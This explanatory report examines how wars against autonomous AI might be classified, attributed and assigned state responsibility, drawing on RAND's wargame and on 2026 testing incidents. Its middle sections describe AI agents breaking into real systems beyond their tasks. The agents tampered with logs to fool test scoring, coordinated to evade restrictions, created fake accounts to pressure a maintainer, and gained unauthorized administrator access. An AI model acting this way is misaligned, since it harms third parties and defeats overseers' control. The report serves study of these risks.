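# How military and legal analysts classify wars against autonomous AI systems

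## What has to be classified, and which categories exist

A war against an autonomous AI system would be a conflict in which software that no person directs attacks a country's armed forces, power and water supply, or banks. No such war has happened, but classification still matters because a government's response to an attack depends on what it thinks the attack is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked players acting as senior US officials to respond to a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. The players favoured "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In the second half of the exercise, which RAND called the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls.

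### Three situations behind one phrase

People use "AI war" for three different situations. In the most familiar, a state uses AI as a weapon or as part of one. Al-Monitor (2026) mentions AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in the conflicts in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. AI changes how the parties to these conflicts fight, but not who the parties are.

A state's AI may also do something its operators did not intend. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, gives the example of an autonomous system that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one because its pattern recognition fails. An investigator can still examine the state that fielded the weapon, the commander who sent it and the chain of orders.

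An AI may also act with no human directing it, which is the situation covered here. In RAND's scenario, the agents spread through the world's digital infrastructure and undermine economies and militaries. Nobody knows their motives, and there is no commander to question or government to protest to.

An event's category can change as the event unfolds. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) concerns fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations, and urges states to develop ways of degrading one that goes rogue. Such an agent would begin as an ordinary weapon. It might then break into a network it was not ordered to enter, while its operators could still call it back. If they lost that ability and the attacks continued, nobody would be directing the agent any more. An analyst would have to work out when control was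 lost, because responsibility for the harm before and after that point might differ.

### Three systems of classification

Lawyers and commanders work with the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Yordanova, in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts*, gives the definition that lawyers cite most, which comes from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Under this definition, an armed conflict exists when states resort to armed force against each other, or when there is protracted armed violence between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Conflicts between states are international armed conflicts, and the others are non-international armed conflicts. Peacetime law governs violence that fits neither category, however destructive it is.

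Researchers who study war across decades keep datasets. The best known come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden and the Correlates of War project in the United States. Their coders look at who the warring parties were and whether deaths in fighting between them, called battle-related deaths, reached a fixed threshold. An entry in a dataset creates no obligations, but it determines what later scholars count when they say that wars have become more or less common.

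Planners use looser, strategic labels such as "world war", "insurgency" and "terrorism". They pick a label because it suggests what sort of problem they face, which agencies should lead and which past campaigns might hold lessons. No treaty defines a world war, and states have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism.

The three systems are used to answer different questions, so one event can carry several labels without contradiction. Almost everybody considered the attacks of 11 September 2001 terrorism. NATO treated them as an armed attack on a member. American prosecutors treated them as a crime and tried one conspirator, Zacarias Moussaoui, in a civilian court. Following their coding rules, the Uppsala researchers list the fighting between the United States and al-Qaida as a conflict over the government of the United States, even though it took place mostly in Asia. The Robot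 Insurgency scenario could also receive different labels. A lawyer might find no armed conflict in it and a dataset coder might find no battle-related deaths, while a planner might consult a manual on insurgency.

### What a legal label changes

Of the three kinds of label, the legal ones most directly affect what people may do to each other. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters on sight. They must always distinguish the people they may attack from those they must protect, a rule that Yordanova describes as a cornerstone of the law of armed conflict. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the hostilities. Outside an armed conflict, these rules do not apply, and nobody is a lawful target merely for belonging to the other side.

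In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito and Godsoe (2026) consider a civilian who launches a system of many autonomous cyber agents and then disengages. Under guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued in 2009, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if, among other things, the harm follows from the civilian's act in one causal step. The launch fails this test because the system's own later decisions produce the harm. The guidance makes an exception for acts that form an integral part of a joint operation, but Saito and Godsoe argue that the exception presupposes other human contributors later in the causal chain, and in this case there are none. If they are right, a civilian who set off a devastating attack this way could keep their immunity from being attacked, though they could still be arrested.

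Arrest falls under the rules of law enforcement. Police may kill intentionally only when they cannot otherwise protect life, and they need legal authority to seize a computer, plus a foreign government's help if the computer is abroad. Armed forces in an armed conflict have much more latitude. They may destroy a data centre if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and if the expected civilian harm is not excessive relative to that advantage. If hostile agents run on rented machines in a commercial data centre that also holds hospital records, police would treat the owner as a victim and a witness, while a commander might treat the building as a target and would have to consider the hospital records when assessing civilian harm.

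How an attack is classified can also affect whether allies become involved. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits NATO's members to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. A crime or an industrial accident does not trigger that commitment. The article does not require the attacker to be a state, and the allies have invoked it only once, after a non-state group carried out the September 11 attacks in 2001. Whether they would invoke it against an attacker with no human members is an open question.

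With this much at stake, governments have a reason to coin convenient terms. Kgomosotho finds examples of this in the past two decades. Counterterrorism policy after 2001 introduced "expanded imminence" and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state claims a right to use force inside another state that does not suppress an armed group on its territory. Armed drones brought "signature strikes" and the "global battlefield". States still disagree about whether any of these terms describes lawful conduct.

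The same note applies this history to AI. The US Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagements" for force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and its policy is to make such engagements less likely. Kgomosotho objects that most if not all of them would be indiscriminate attacks, which the law prohibits outright, and that a duty to minimise them is weaker than a duty never to commit them. This goes somewhat too far, because the law of armed conflict judges attackers largely by what they knew and what precautions they took, so an honest mistake after proper precautions is not automatically a violation. The wider warning still holds, because a new phrase in a policy document does not change legal obligations. States change those by agreement, either through a treaty or through consistent practice that they accept as law.

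A government could also use the phrase "rogue AI" to disown a weapon it had launched, or to claim wartime powers against what was really a crime.

### Autonomous weapons and AI adversaries

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after a person has activated it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it in the definitions of the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. It is broad enough to include missile interceptors and landmines. Some scholars add requirements, such as the system's ability to change its own internal states and perhaps its own rules of operation. Lundgren and Wood reject this narrower definition because no state could lawfully field a weapon that met it, so adopting it would prejudge whether autonomous weapons should be banned.

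Their own base definition stays close to the standard one. They add that the system must be "machine-based", which excludes attack dogs and human soldiers, and that it need only have the relevant abilities "if properly functioning". Under the second addition, an autonomous weapon that malfunctions and hits a bus is still classified as an autonomous weapon, and the people who sent it are still answerable as its users.

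In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that this definition is broad because it depends on what a system can do. A sensor or an analysis program might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack.

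Read literally, the definition might cover an AI that had seized a fleet of armed drones, since no human would be operating it. It would not cover an AI that shut down a power grid without killing anyone. But the diplomats were plainly not thinking of either case. In a UN transcript of the talks, the chair explains one phrase in the definition by referring to "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that states also agree that people must stay in command of these weapons and answer for them. Under Lundgren and Wood's more general definition, an autonomous system likewise pursues a goal or mission "set by a human deployer".

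An AI adversary is an AI system, or a group of them, that does serious harm while no human directs it. The closest match in the 2026 literature is the profile in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how intelligence analysts might detect AI outside human control. The study calls such an AI "a fundamentally novel category of threat actor" because existing frameworks assume that attackers have human motives and work at human speed. It explicitly excludes AI that human attackers direct. It uses the language of threat actors because it is useful, and makes no claim about whether machines have intentions. This report uses "adversary" in the same way.

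An AI system can be an adversary only if the people responsible for it have lost control of it, meaning they can no longer direct or stop it. An uncontrolled system that harms nobody is not an adversary, and loss of control does not imply hostility. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, from accidental ones, such as a crowd of agents whose automated competition for resources drains an energy supply before anyone can step in. It recommends escalating responses for adversarial cases and something like a circuit breaker for accidental ones. Both kinds can do serious harm with nobody in charge, and a government may be unable to tell which it faces in the first hours of an attack.

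It is harder to classify an AI as a weapon or an adversary when a person gives it a vague goal and leaves. Someone who orders an agent to disable a named radar station is using a weapon, but someone who tells it to "cause trouble" for a country has directed it much less. Saito and Godsoe sort operations on a five-level scale by how specifically the human set the goal, which seems the right thing to measure. They add that current technical instruments for AI governance do not record this, so an investigator may have to reconstruct the order afterwards.

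Legal writing on AI and war is overwhelmingly about autonomous weapons. The reference entry on the subject, *Warfare* (2026), is an overview of lethal autonomous weapons. Harper's *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?* (2024) looks beyond weapons, but it treats AI as an adviser to human decision-makers.

Diplomacy explains part of this, because states have discussed these weapons under a UN weapons convention for more than ten years and scholars have followed the talks. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will still spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, but its legal force is undecided.

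The deeper reason is that the law of armed conflict places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. The ICRC (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Such a ban would give a commander a reason to hold back, but it would not restrain an AI that has no commander. The draft UN text also recognises that responsibility cannot pass to machines, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026). This principle is sensible where a human launched the weapon, but it gives little guidance where no human did. Yordanova adds that this branch of law has usually reacted to events. For instance, the 1925 protocol prohibiting the use of poison gas came after the gas had been used in the First World War.

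Analysts have had few real events to react to so far, and most of the thinking about AI adversaries has come from security researchers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a RAND expert had urged policymakers to plan for an AI with enough agency to count as "an independent actor on the global stage". The closest real events are two small security incidents from July 2026, which *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists as cases of loss of control. One was at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the other involved OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. Both happened while people were testing AI models, and neither involved armed violence.

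## Finding out who or what attacked

Technical attribution means finding out which machines, software and people an attack came from. Investigators study the traces left in the victim's systems, the machines the attacker worked from, the attacker's tools and the likely motive. They usually reach a level of confidence rather than proof. Legal attribution comes afterwards, and is the finding, under legal rules, that an act counts as that of a particular state.

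The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures shows how investigators combine different kinds of evidence when the attackers are human. Investigators recovered the program that had erased the studio's computers. It resembled code from earlier North Korean attacks, and internet addresses written into it had communicated with machines that the FBI already associated with North Korea. Sony was also about to release a comedy about assassinating the country's leader, which North Korea had publicly denounced. The FBI blamed the North Korean government in less than a month. Some security researchers doubted the conclusion, but the FBI could at least compare the evidence with what it knew about a familiar adversary that had an obvious grievance.

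### How the evidence weakens when the attacker is an AI

All of this evidence is harder to use against an AI agent, a program that pursues a task through many steps without waiting for instructions. The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents responsible belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from beginning to end, but not whose system it was.

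Traces are the records of what happened inside the victim's network, such as logins, commands and copied files. Human intruders type at human speed and tend to work at certain hours, so investigators can use the records to guess how many people were involved and in which time zone. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from many agents, and some of the activity was a decoy. It used AI models to read the log in hours, when such work usually takes days. At first the leading commercial models blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

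Investigators also need records they can trust. The agents in this case tried to tamper with logs, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They were trying to fool the software that scored their test, not the investigators at Hugging Face, but an agent that can alter one log may well be able to alter another.

Attackers, whether human or AI, often work from rented or stolen machines. A human hacker eventually has to log in or pay a bill, and investigators wait for that slip. An agent that nobody directs has no such person behind it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from many short-lived virtual computers and kept moving their control points between public services. OpenAI later explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they had also taken over an application belonging to a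 customer of Modal, another cloud company. Tracing that connection would have led an investigator to another victim.

If copies of an agent are running in a dozen countries, an investigator can correctly trace the attack to any one of them without learning who started it. Switching off the machines in one country may not stop the attack.

Tools help identify a group of hackers when the group writes its own and uses them repeatedly. Even then, they can mislead. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that imitated North Korean tools, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers. With an AI agent, the main tool is the model, which thousands of unconnected people may be using. Hugging Face could see that the software around the model resembled a kit for security research, but not whether the model was a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had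 bypassed or an open-weight one with no safeguards.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can search its records for the customer who was using it at the time. Nobody keeps such records for a model that people have downloaded, so identifying the model only narrows the suspects to everyone who has a copy. The use of a Chinese model also would not be good evidence that the attacker was Chinese.

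Motive is weak evidence by itself, but it often persuades officials that the other clues point to a particular government. Hugging Face saw an intruder take internal datasets and credentials, as a spy or a thief might. The agents were actually searching other companies' servers for solutions to ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises that OpenAI had given them as a test. Hugging Face probably could not have guessed this.

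When investigators find out which group built and launched a piece of malware, they generally know who is behind the attack. With an AI agent, they would have to find out where it came from and, separately, whether anybody is directing it now. In the Hugging Face case, the agent came from OpenAI and nobody was directing it.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND posed this problem to people who might have to act before investigators had solved it. Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as cabinet-level officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

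The report's table lists 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between runs. The fourth had eleven officials and no analysts, while the third had only one official. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other senior political appointees.

The scenario begins in late 2025 or early 2026 with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and an intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss possible culprits and decide what to recommend.

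In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn about the uncontrolled AI agents. By then the agents have begun taking control of factories, and they do not communicate with anybody.

#### Three suspects, three responses

Players who suspected China saw the attack as an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would stop China from moving elsewhere, especially in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were to blame, players thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI agents could spread further.

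China was therefore the enemy under one theory and a desirable or essential partner under the others. The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise forces against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation on network security. If the United States prepared for war with China when an AI was responsible, it could lose the partner it most needed and perhaps start a second crisis. But if China was responsible, sharing details of US defences with it would help the attacker.

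Learning the answer in the second turn did not fully remove the tension. The players wanted a back channel to the Chinese government for dealing with the AI, but they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. Doing both seems possible, since rivals have often kept a hotline open while deterring each other. But it takes preparation, and the players thought the diplomatic arrangements would be hard to set up in the time they had.

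The players also worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. This is worrying when attribution is slow, because officials would feel the strongest pressure to act when they knew least about whom to act against.

#### Measures for any attacker

The players used the term "no-regret" responses for measures that seemed worthwhile whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

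Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who depends on it, including people who might be helping with the response. Players in all four runs of the game questioned whether the government could carry out a large-scale shutdown. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed cooperation from the companies, some of them abroad, that make and operate the machines. They asked for estimates of the economic and social damage that their emergency measures would cause.

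#### What the players wanted to know

Several of their requests concerned attribution. They wanted a reliable way to find out where the agents came from or who owned them, partly so that they could rally other countries. They also wanted to know whether the attack was accidental or intentional. If it was an accident, they might need the developer's help to stop the agents, while if it was deliberate, they would have to ask what the people behind it planned to do next.

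In the second turn, participants wanted something like a psychological profile of the AI, because they could not talk to it and had to guess at its aims. They thought capturing and studying copies of the model would help, but many pointed out that most people with the skills to do this are employed by private AI companies. Some proposed building those skills inside government, and others proposed a standing arrangement for borrowing the companies' experts.

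Players in every run also wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They asked for rules of engagement (instructions on when and against what armed forces may use force) that cover such an attacker. Existing rules are written for an enemy with people and equipment in identifiable places. A commander applying them to copies of an AI running on civilian computers without the owners' consent would have to work out what counts as the enemy and how much damage to those computers is acceptable.

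The two groups that discussed the public's role did not settle what it should be. Some members thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment that the response depended on.

#### How far to trust the exercise

The exercise gives good reason to think that officials would want to know the attacker's identity before choosing a response, and that the responses they would choose conflict. It can't support much more than that, because RAND ran it only four times and adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. RAND invited mainly people who already worked on AI or had an interest in it. Its analysts drew the findings from notes of the discussions and didn't publish how many players favoured each response. Everybody played an American official, so nobody had to decide, as a Chinese official,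 whether to believe an American claim that a rogue AI was loose.

RAND also scripted the attribution. The designers had chosen in advance to emphasise loss of control, and the players received confirmation after a week, so they never had to weigh a disputed intelligence assessment that put the chance of a rogue AI at, say, 60 per cent. The players recommended isolating data centres and contacting China, but the game had no way to test whether either would have helped. RAND planned further runs in which players might have a rapid attribution capability, to see what difference it made.

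### How investigators traced the incidents of 2026

A series of incidents in 2026 provides some evidence about how attribution works outside a game. Most happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the developer typically switches off some of the model's safeguards and asks it to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In these cases the models also got into real systems.

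Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reconstructed it and reported it to law enforcement, but did not find out whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found out after a security alert on 19 July drew its attention to unusual activity in its own network. The next day its staff connected the activity with the break-in, and on 21 July, about ten days after the break-in began, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

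OpenAI could have known earlier, because one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant this was, so the tests resumed.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, each affecting a different organisation. Anthropic reached two of the victims in the following days, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic missed a case from January, which it found in August and disclosed in September. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

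The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected its own case much faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team saw unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The team traced the activity to 10 of 122 runs of a single test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The data left through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, so recipients would have struggled to trace it to the British government.

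In the most serious of these runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. That person did not accept the code. To an outsider, the attack would have looked like the work of several people, so even the apparent number of attackers can be misleading.

CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed a similar case. Deven Desai, a scholar of technology law, notes in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems and that OpenAI's agents also hacked government sites.

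Outsiders connected the activity to its source in only one of the well-documented cases. Independent researchers found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, where AI agents were sharing answers to a research task and discussing how to get around their restrictions. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed it (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Without such confirmation, an agent's statement about its origin would be poor evidence, since anyone could instruct an agent to claim it belonged to someone else.

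In all the other cases where the tracing is on record, the organisation running the agents identified them because it had complete logs and a reason to look. It also chose to publish the result. A government cannot count on any of this in a real attack. A developer facing lawsuits or a military response might keep quiet, and a hostile state certainly would. If an agent had copied itself onto stolen machines, no operator would have a log to search. The fairly quick attributions of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to identify an AI adversary. Anthropic's January case, which went unnoticed for about seven months, may be the better guide.

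#### The harm

The damage in these cases was limited. At Hugging Face, the agents got into a limited set of internal datasets and took credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered the models and datasets it offers to the public. In the case Anthropic considered its worst, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another case, 15 real systems downloaded and ran a malicious package that a model had published. AISI (2026) concluded that its incident caused no real-world harm.

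None of these accounts describes an injury or physical damage, but RAND's scenario begins with 26 deaths. Victims of the real incidents would call them data breaches, and ordinary criminals could have caused most of the same losses.

The operators could also still stop their agents. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and AISI took an hour to stop its agents. These were borderline cases of loss of control, because the operators could intervene but for hours, days or months did not know that they should. OpenAI came closest to losing control, because its agents regained internet access after the company had rebuilt the system they had been exploiting, and then gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

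### Whether the agents "went rogue"

News reports often described these agents as having gone rogue. *Scientific American* used "rogue" in its headline for Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. One of the independent investigators of the Hugging Face case called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in a post on Planned Obsolescence.

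Desai objects to the word "rogue", arguing in Mapping Ignorance that only humans go rogue. Software, he says, pursues the objective people give it, and if they don't specify what it may not do, they should not be surprised when it tries everything. He calls this the "WarGames" problem, after the 1983 film in which a military computer treats nuclear war as a game to be won. He also worries that talk of rogue agents deflects blame from the companies by suggesting they could have done little to prevent the attacks, when he thinks they could have done a lot.

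The developers' own reports offer much support for this. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. It had also set no limits on where they could search. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as people intend. It saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. In the January case, the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up. The testing software did not let it stop, and Muncaster reports that it tried seven more times before breaking into an outside system.

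OpenAI's tests had a similar flaw. None of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI found that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Training had also rewarded some kinds of cheating. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards. It later found that giving the model the instructions and software used in ordinary ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If OpenAI's monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

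According to Bot Mutiny, AISI also accepted that its design choices had partly made the behaviour possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the model's cyber safeguards were off.

But later findings weaken the idea that the agents merely followed badly set tasks. Six weeks after its first report, Anthropic withdrew part of its verdict. The company had relied on the models' step-by-step reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as simulated. On closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

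In the most telling experiment, Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and varied the evidence that its surroundings were real. With stronger evidence, the model acknowledged more often that it might be doing harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The task was the same for all of them, so the difference must lie in the models. Anthropic was cautious about the figures because the newer models always stated, correctly, that they were in a simulation before doing harm.

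Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI independently reached a similar result in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the British test and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in other developers' models, but it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

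The Hugging Face case is the hardest for Desai to explain. According to METR (2026), Greenblatt and two colleagues from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices studying it. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the week the researchers examined. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO".

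Other agents read the same messages and refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. All the agents were working on the same kind of task under the same rules. A badly set task helps explain why many of them were looking for a way out, but not why some took it and others declined.

Desai's remedy, specifying limits, is also incomplete. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives the example of an agent that was asked to move a user up a gym's waiting list and cancelled a stranger's reservation to do so. A rule against cancelling other people's bookings would have prevented this, but nobody can foresee every method a capable agent might find. An agent also has to recognise when a rule applies, which Anthropic's models failed to do.

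Desai seems right about responsibility. The companies chose the tasks, removed the safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, missed warnings, and calling the agents rogue should not excuse any of that. He is less convincing about causes. In its four cases, Anthropic still finds no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight, so "rogue" describes those agents poorly if it means having an agenda. But OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and some took up aims that no person had given them, even if those aims grew out of their attempts to pass a test.

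The evidence also makes it harder to tell accident from intent, as the RAND players wanted to do. No human at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face, so from the company's side it was an accident. But the agents planned the break-in over several days. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American policy research centre CSIS, describes a range from ordinary errors, such as false statements, to deliberate attempts to get around oversight. An investigator would probably do better to place an incident on such a range and record separately what the humans intended.

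Investigating such incidents takes time and access. METR wants companies to log them systematically and to investigate the most serious ones to find the "motives" behind them, preferably with independent researchers, The Decoder reports. Anthropic had every transcript and could rerun its models at will, and it still needed six weeks to correct its first explanation. A government facing an attack like the one in RAND's scenario would have neither the transcripts nor the ability to rerun the model in the first week unless it had already identified the developer and the developer was willing to help.

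## Tracing responsibility when no state ordered the attack

A government that wants compensation, or a legal ground for retaliating, has to show that the attack counts as the act of a particular state. Identifying the machines and software behind the attack is not enough. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this finding from political attribution, in which one government publicly blames another. A government can base a public accusation on intelligence alone, but the accusation by itself does not entitle it to take countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty, that would otherwise be unlawful.

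The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the rules on state responsibility in articles it completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts treat most of them as customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The breach need not cause damage, as Boutin points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. The injured state has to prove intent only if the obligation itself requires it, as the ban on genocide does.

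### Who operated the AI, and for whom?

An analyst starts with the operator's official status. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state, whether the organ is an army, a court or a small agency. US Cyber Command, for example, is a state organ. A body without that status in national law can still be a de facto organ if it depends completely on the state and has no freedom of its own.

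Of the 2026 incidents, the one at the UK's AI Security Institute falls under Article 4 because a government body ran the tests. To hold Britain responsible, an injured state would also have to show that the intrusion breached an obligation, and states disagree about whether an intrusion that does no lasting damage breaches one.

An operator that was not a state organ may still have had public powers. Article 5 covers, for example, a private firm that the law authorises to conduct cyber operations for the government. In Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), Samuli Haataja considers such a firm, whose program learns from earlier attacks, spreads further than anyone intended and damages networks in a third country. The damage is still attributable to the state, but if the firm adds a feature that holds civilians' files to ransom for its own profit,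 the ransom scheme is not.

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, and of bodies with public powers, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. In a case decided in 1929, Mexican officers had failed to extort money from a French boarding-house keeper named Caire, so they took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had worn uniform and used army premises. Haataja points out that Article 7 concerns the official who used an AI program, so the rule does not depend on whether the program followed its instructions.

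Many hackers who work for states have no public powers, but Article 8 applies to people or groups who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. A state that hires a company to attack another country's industrial control systems is also responsible if the malware spreads to a third country, because the spread is incidental to the job. It is not responsible if the company later uses the malware against a different country for its own reasons.

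Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for an attack afterwards if it acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own, clearly and at the highest level of government. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found in 1980 that Iran had done this when its leaders endorsed the militants' seizure of the US embassy in Tehran and prolonged the occupation. Approval alone is not enough, but Chen and colleagues report a suggestion that a state might adopt an attack by using its own cyber forces to shield the attackers.

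Article 11 may fit an AI better than the other rules because it refers only to "conduct", while Articles 4, 5 and 8 refer to persons, groups or entities. However, the Commission was surely thinking of people when it wrote Article 11.

### Effective control and overall control

Article 8 does not specify how much control a state needs. The ICJ set the stricter standard, effective control, in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States over the contras, rebels whom the US had paid, trained and armed. The court decided that this support did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States controlled the specific operations in which the abuses took place, and the contras could have committed them without that control. Chen and colleagues describe effective control as lasting from the start of an operation to its end,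 with the state keeping the power to thwart it.

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser standard, overall control, in its 1999 appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. A state met this standard for an organised armed group if it financed, trained or equipped the group and also helped to organise or plan its activities, even if it did not direct each operation.

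The ICJ declined to adopt the overall control standard in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide. It thought the standard would make states responsible for too much, but accepted that it might be suitable for deciding whether an armed conflict is international. Most courts and scholars still use effective control for state responsibility. Some would prefer overall control for cyberattacks, because states can help hackers in many deniable ways, but Chen and colleagues consider it premature to call this the law. Merely sheltering hackers, tolerating them or giving them tools does not satisfy Article 8.

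Both standards assume that the state is dealing with people. Overall control requires a group whose leaders can plan with the state's officers and whose members carry out the plans, so even a loose collective of human hackers might fall outside it. A swarm of AI agents may have no leaders, and once it is running on stolen computers, it needs no pay, training or weapons from a government. A state might supply the model, the first computers and the goal, which is more than the United States contributed to the contras, yet be unable to call off a single attack. The judges who framed these standards never had to consider a sponsor in that position.

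### Is the AI a tool or an agent?

Lawyers disagree about whether growing autonomy weakens a state's responsibility for an AI. Jaemin Lee thinks it might, an argument that Rohit Gupta summarises and rejects in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024). Lee argues that AI systems may one day exceed human control so far that they need their own legal personality. It would then be hard to hold a creator or owner responsible if they neither knew about nor controlled what the system did. Lee also suggests keeping states responsible by treating an AI to which a state has delegated authority as one of that state's organs.

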